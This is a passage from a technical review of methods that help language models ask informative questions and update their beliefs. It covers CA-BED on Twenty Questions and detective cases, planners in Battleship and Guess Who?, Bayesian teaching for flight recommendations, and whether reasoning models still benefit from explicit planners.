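*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tree of possible conversations. The program takes three proposed questions, considers each possible answer, and then considers three follow-up questions to each answer. At the end of every branch, it calculates how far entropy has fallen. It averages over the answers, weighted by their probability, and takes the best follow-up question, because the questioner can choose only the questions. With yes/no questions, two steps give 36 branches, and every further step multiplies the number by six. Saving and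 reusing the model's estimates keeps the amount of computation manageable.

CA-BED also softens each update. The published formula multiplies the model's estimate of an answer's probability by 0.7 and adds 0.3, so a candidate that the model considers incompatible with an answer still keeps 30% of its weight relative to one that fits perfectly. The program names a target when its probability exceeds 0.8. If two candidates are equally likely, one answer that fits only the first raises that candidate's probability to 0.77, and a second such answer raises it to 0.92, which is enough to name it.

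The team tested the planner on 111 common animals, objects, places and foods in Twenty Questions, and on the detective cases from AR-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat both asked and answered the questions. CA-BED raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.9% in Twenty Questions and from 27.6% to 46.0% in the detective cases. On average, it raised success by 21.8 percentage points and used 1.8 more turns. The difference in length was larger among successful Twenty Questions games, which averaged 11.7 turns with CA-BED and 7.7 with the baseline, although CA-BED also won harder games.

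Some of CA-BED's gain over plain prompting may come from the list of candidates it needs at the start. The description of plain prompting mentions only the conversation history. In Pedrozo and colleagues' city game, seeing the list of candidates alone halved the best model's number of turns.

### How much the look-ahead contributes

The comparison with plain prompting changes several things at once. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a planner that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a closer comparison. It also looks ahead, but it eliminates every candidate that an answer seems to contradict. Arnould and colleagues ran it in its original form and with softened updates.

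| Planner | Detective cases solved | Average turns | Twenty Questions won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 2.7 | 60.4% | 7.2 |
| With soft updates, stopping at 0.8 | 33.0% | 5.3 | 90.1% | 12.8 |
| With soft updates, stopping only at certainty | 41.0% | 10.0 | 89.2% | 19.8 |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 7.9 | 82.9% | 12.8 |

All four rows use a two-step look-ahead, so it can't explain the differences between them. In Twenty Questions, soft updates alone raised the older planner's success by 30 points, to slightly above CA-BED's. The older planner's main fault was therefore that it permanently removed candidates after one imperfect answer.

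In the detective cases, the original planner usually eliminated all but one of the five suspects in under three questions, and was correct only slightly more often than plain prompting. Arnould and colleagues attribute CA-BED's lead over the softened version, 46.0% to 33.0%, to its graded estimates of the evidence. The softened version also lost accuracy by stopping too soon, since it reached 41.0% when it used all ten turns. With about 100 cases, the remaining five-point gap could easily be chance.

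Another version of CA-BED keeps the soft updates but lets the questioner ask questions with several possible answers, and it estimates the chance of each. It won 89.2% of the Twenty Questions games and averaged 8.1 turns in the games it won. Allowing a wider range of answers reduced the number of turns.

### Battleship, with a separate fix for each skill

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) is the study that separates the skills most clearly. It turns the board game Battleship into a game for two partners. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. One partner, the Captain, can ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots, in any order. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions.

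The main score, F1, combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. A player who hits all 14 ship tiles in 28 shots gets 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second, for an F1 of 0.67.

Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. The answerers were right 92.5% of the time. The questioners asked an average of 8.2 questions and scored 0.615. The researchers then tested models in each role and developed a way to improve each skill.

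To answer a question, the model translates it into a short Python program and runs it on the board instead of replying directly. Across 15 models, combining code with written reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.5%, which is close to chance, to 82.8%, while GPT-5 rose from 92.4% to 94.0%. The method worked best on questions that can be answered from the board alone. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 72.8% to 95.3%, but only from 60.4% to 79.4% on questions that depend on the conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?"

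**Asking.** The model proposes up to ten questions, which are also turned into programs. The planner runs each one on a large sample of possible boards and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so a question can provide at most 0.53 bits. For Llama-4-Scout, a small model, the expected gain rose from 0.24 to 0.47 bits per question, and the share of questions that could provide no information fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

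**Shooting.** The planner fires at the tile that contains a ship on the largest weighted share of the sampled boards.

The planner decides whether to ask a question or shoot by comparing its estimates of the best available hit chance now and after the best question. It multiplies the second estimate by 0.95 because a hit now is worth slightly more than one later. If the best tile has a 40% chance and a question would raise that to 50%, the discounted figure is 47.5%, so the planner asks. If the question would raise it only to 42%, the discounted figure is 39.9%, so the planner shoots.

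The table gives the F1 scores over 54 games. GPT-5 was the answerer throughout.

| Who does what | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model does everything | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Planner picks the questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Planner picks the shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Planner picks both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Planner also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | Not tested |

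Better questions alone hardly helped the two weaker models, whose main problem in this game was using what they had learned. Llama-4-Scout's questions became almost twice as informative, but its score rose by only 0.026 because it still couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When the model kept its original questions and the planner chose the shots, the score rose by 0.318.

### The small model that beat GPT-5

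With all three fixes to the questioner, the small model Llama-4-Scout beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards, up from 8%, and beat GPT-5 in 67%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, about 1% of the $143.83 for GPT-5's. These costs cover only the questioner, since GPT-5 gave the answers in both cases.

Much of the improvement comes from the planner. Grand and colleagues also tested a program that asks no questions and fires at the tile most likely to be a hit, given the hits and misses so far. It scored 0.614, the same as the people, so a questioner that uses this kind of program starts at the human level before it asks anything. Llama-4-Scout's own questions added about 0.07, choosing better questions added another 0.06, and better timing added 0.02.

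The human baseline is also an average across players. In *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Valerio Pepe, one of the study's two lead researchers, says expert players are still hard for any model to beat.

The planner depends on a hand-written program that can generate legal boards and test any question on them. Such a program is easy to write for ships on a grid but much harder for diseases or tastes. The team also tested the method on Guess Who?, in which the questioner has eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. A language model checked which characters fitted each answer.

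| Who does what in Guess Who? | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model does everything | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Planner picks the questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Planner makes the guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Planner does both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

In Guess Who?, better questions clearly helped on their own, and GPT-4o gained more from them than from the better guess. The results probably differ between the games because in Guess Who? the model can compare a list of characters with eight answers, whereas in Battleship it has to work out what each answer implies about the position of every ship.

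Human answers can also violate the planner's assumptions. In one game, the questioner asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the answerer said yes, which led the questioner to fire at a tile and hit another ship. The planner assumes a fixed error rate of 10%, so it treats this helpful lie as a random mistake. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each partner's reliability during the game.

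### Training a model to update its belief

Unlike a planner, which has to run in every conversation, training changes the model once. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that recommendation tasks may need training because untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of working out what a particular user wants.

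The training method comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025). The main task has five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 possible sets of weights. The model asks no questions, so the task tests only updating.

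Bayesian teaching trains the model on the flights an ideal assistant would recommend from the evidence so far, even when those recommendations are wrong. Suppose a user cares most about stops but has so far picked the cheapest flight each time. The ideal assistant may wrongly recommend another cheap flight, but this example teaches the model what the evidence supported. The more obvious method, training on the flight the user actually chose, would teach the model to make a choice that nothing in the conversation justified.

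*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian teaching with training on the true choices in Gemma-2 9B, a small 2024 model. The model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% of the time after training on the true choices. The untrained model was close to the one-third expected by chance. This measure favours Bayesian teaching, which trains the model to imitate the ideal assistant.

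The Bayesian-taught model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

The researchers then estimated each model's belief with linear probes, which are simple formulas that learn to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. The belief they read from the Bayesian-taught model was closer to the correct one than the belief they read from the model trained on correct answers. They also calculated the recommendation that each model's belief would justify. The Bayesian-taught model did about as well as its belief allowed, but the other model didn't use all the information in its belief. Copying the Bayesian-taught model's belief into the other model improved the other model's recommendations, but they were still worse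 than the Bayesian-taught model's.

Qiu reports that the skill carries over to new domains, including hotel recommendations and web shopping. This matters because a model that had only memorised how people choose flights would be of little use elsewhere. But these tasks still describe the options by a few features and show the model what the user chose, so they don't test whether it can find out about a feature nobody has mentioned.

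### Training a model to ask about preferences

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask questions, using an idea from diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise that researchers added. They start with a complete user profile, have a model write a question that the profile can answer, and delete that answer from the profile. They repeat this until little is left. They then train the questioner on these steps in reverse, so that it learns which question would recover the next missing piece.

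For example, if a profile says that someone likes thrillers, prefers slow ones and dislikes gore, the method may delete the dislike of gore first and the taste for thrillers last. Reversing this order teaches the questioner to ask about genre before details. Training reportedly improved this general-to-specific questioning.

The method needs profiles that already list the user's preferences. It can't directly teach a model to help the first-time buyers whom Saracay and colleagues describe, because it can't delete a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

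### Remedies that did little on AR-Bench

Similar methods helped much less on AR-Bench. Zhou and colleagues tried Uncertainty of Thoughts, fine-tuning on example dialogues, and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The gains were modest at best, and the models remained far from reliable.

Arnould and colleagues attribute the planner's trouble to its hard yes/no splits, which work poorly when the search space is large or the answers are ambiguous. Both conditions hold in AR-Bench. If a model proposes 20 of the number game's 5,040 codes at random, the right one is among them only 0.4% of the time, and the planner can't lead the questioner to a code that is missing from its list. Sorting the codes into two groups also discards much of the information in each reply. An ordinary program can check every code, so the trouble comes from relying on a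 language model to list them rather than from the size of the space itself.

A situation puzzle has no list of candidate answers. The target is a story, and possible stories overlap. "He had a twin" and "he let his twin take the blame" can both be partly right, so a question doesn't divide the stories into one group to keep and one to discard. The planner also has no clear stopping point, because a story can always have another detail.

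In the detective cases, a short list of suspects isn't enough either, because a statement from one of them often shifts suspicion without clearing anyone. A planner that has to treat each statement as a yes or a no will sometimes rule out the murderer.

Fine-tuning probably runs into a related problem. Whether a question is good depends on which possibilities remain, and these differ in each new case. A model can learn the style of a good interrogation from examples without learning to work out which suspect the last answer points to. Preference optimisation also requires a judgement about which of two questions is better. A program could calculate this in the training games of Mazzaccara and colleagues, which had eight candidates each. When the set of possible stories is undefined, someone has to judge, and any errors they make become part of the training.

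### Whether reasoning models still need a planner

Most of the planners' large gains were with models that answer without long private reasoning. To test whether newer models still benefit, Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it on Twenty Questions with three open-weight reasoning models from 2026: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. They compared it with a single prompt that left all the updating to the model. With only that prompt, the models did at least as well as with the planner throughout the game, and better in parts of it.

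The result supports their claim that such planners may no longer be necessary, but the prompt helped the models. The prompt, which the team calls naive, spells out most of the planner's procedure: the model must list up to ten animals that fit every answer, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each, and ask the best one. The comparison therefore shows that a reasoning model can carry out BED-LLM's steps internally when someone describes them, but not that it would think of them by itself.

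The targets were also all animals. In the original study, simpler rules came closest to BED-LLM on animals, because most questions about them have clear answers. A test on celebrities or film tastes would be harder. With about 40 games per model, a difference of ten percentage points could also go unnoticed.

Results from Battleship, a very different game tested with different models, support the same conclusion. GPT-5 scored 0.716 alone and 0.722 when the planner picked its questions and shots, a negligible difference. Grand and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 may already use effective versions of these strategies internally.

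However, a model that matches a planner can still have much room to improve. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 won only about half of its games on the common set. The planners share many of the model's limits because the model supplies the candidates, the questions and the estimates. If the model never includes the right object among the candidates, the planner cannot find it.

The most practical reason to keep a planner is to save money. Where a program can generate the possibilities, as in Battleship, a small model with a planner can replace a far more expensive one. GPT-4o with the full Battleship planner cost $50.82, about a third as much as GPT-5, and scored higher. The savings are less certain when the list of possibilities is open-ended, because the planner itself has to call the model hundreds of times.

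Filbry and colleagues argue for keeping an explicit belief, though they would drop most of the rules around it. Their models contradicted themselves far more often when related questions came in separate conversations, and a written belief can carry the same numbers from one conversation to the next. It also lets a person check the model's current belief. If it gives 0% to a disease that the tests haven't excluded, a doctor can correct it before the next question, whereas finding the same mistake in thousands of words of reasoning would take much longer. They recommend a system, which they have not yet built, that would let the model reason freely and run code but have it record its belief after each step.
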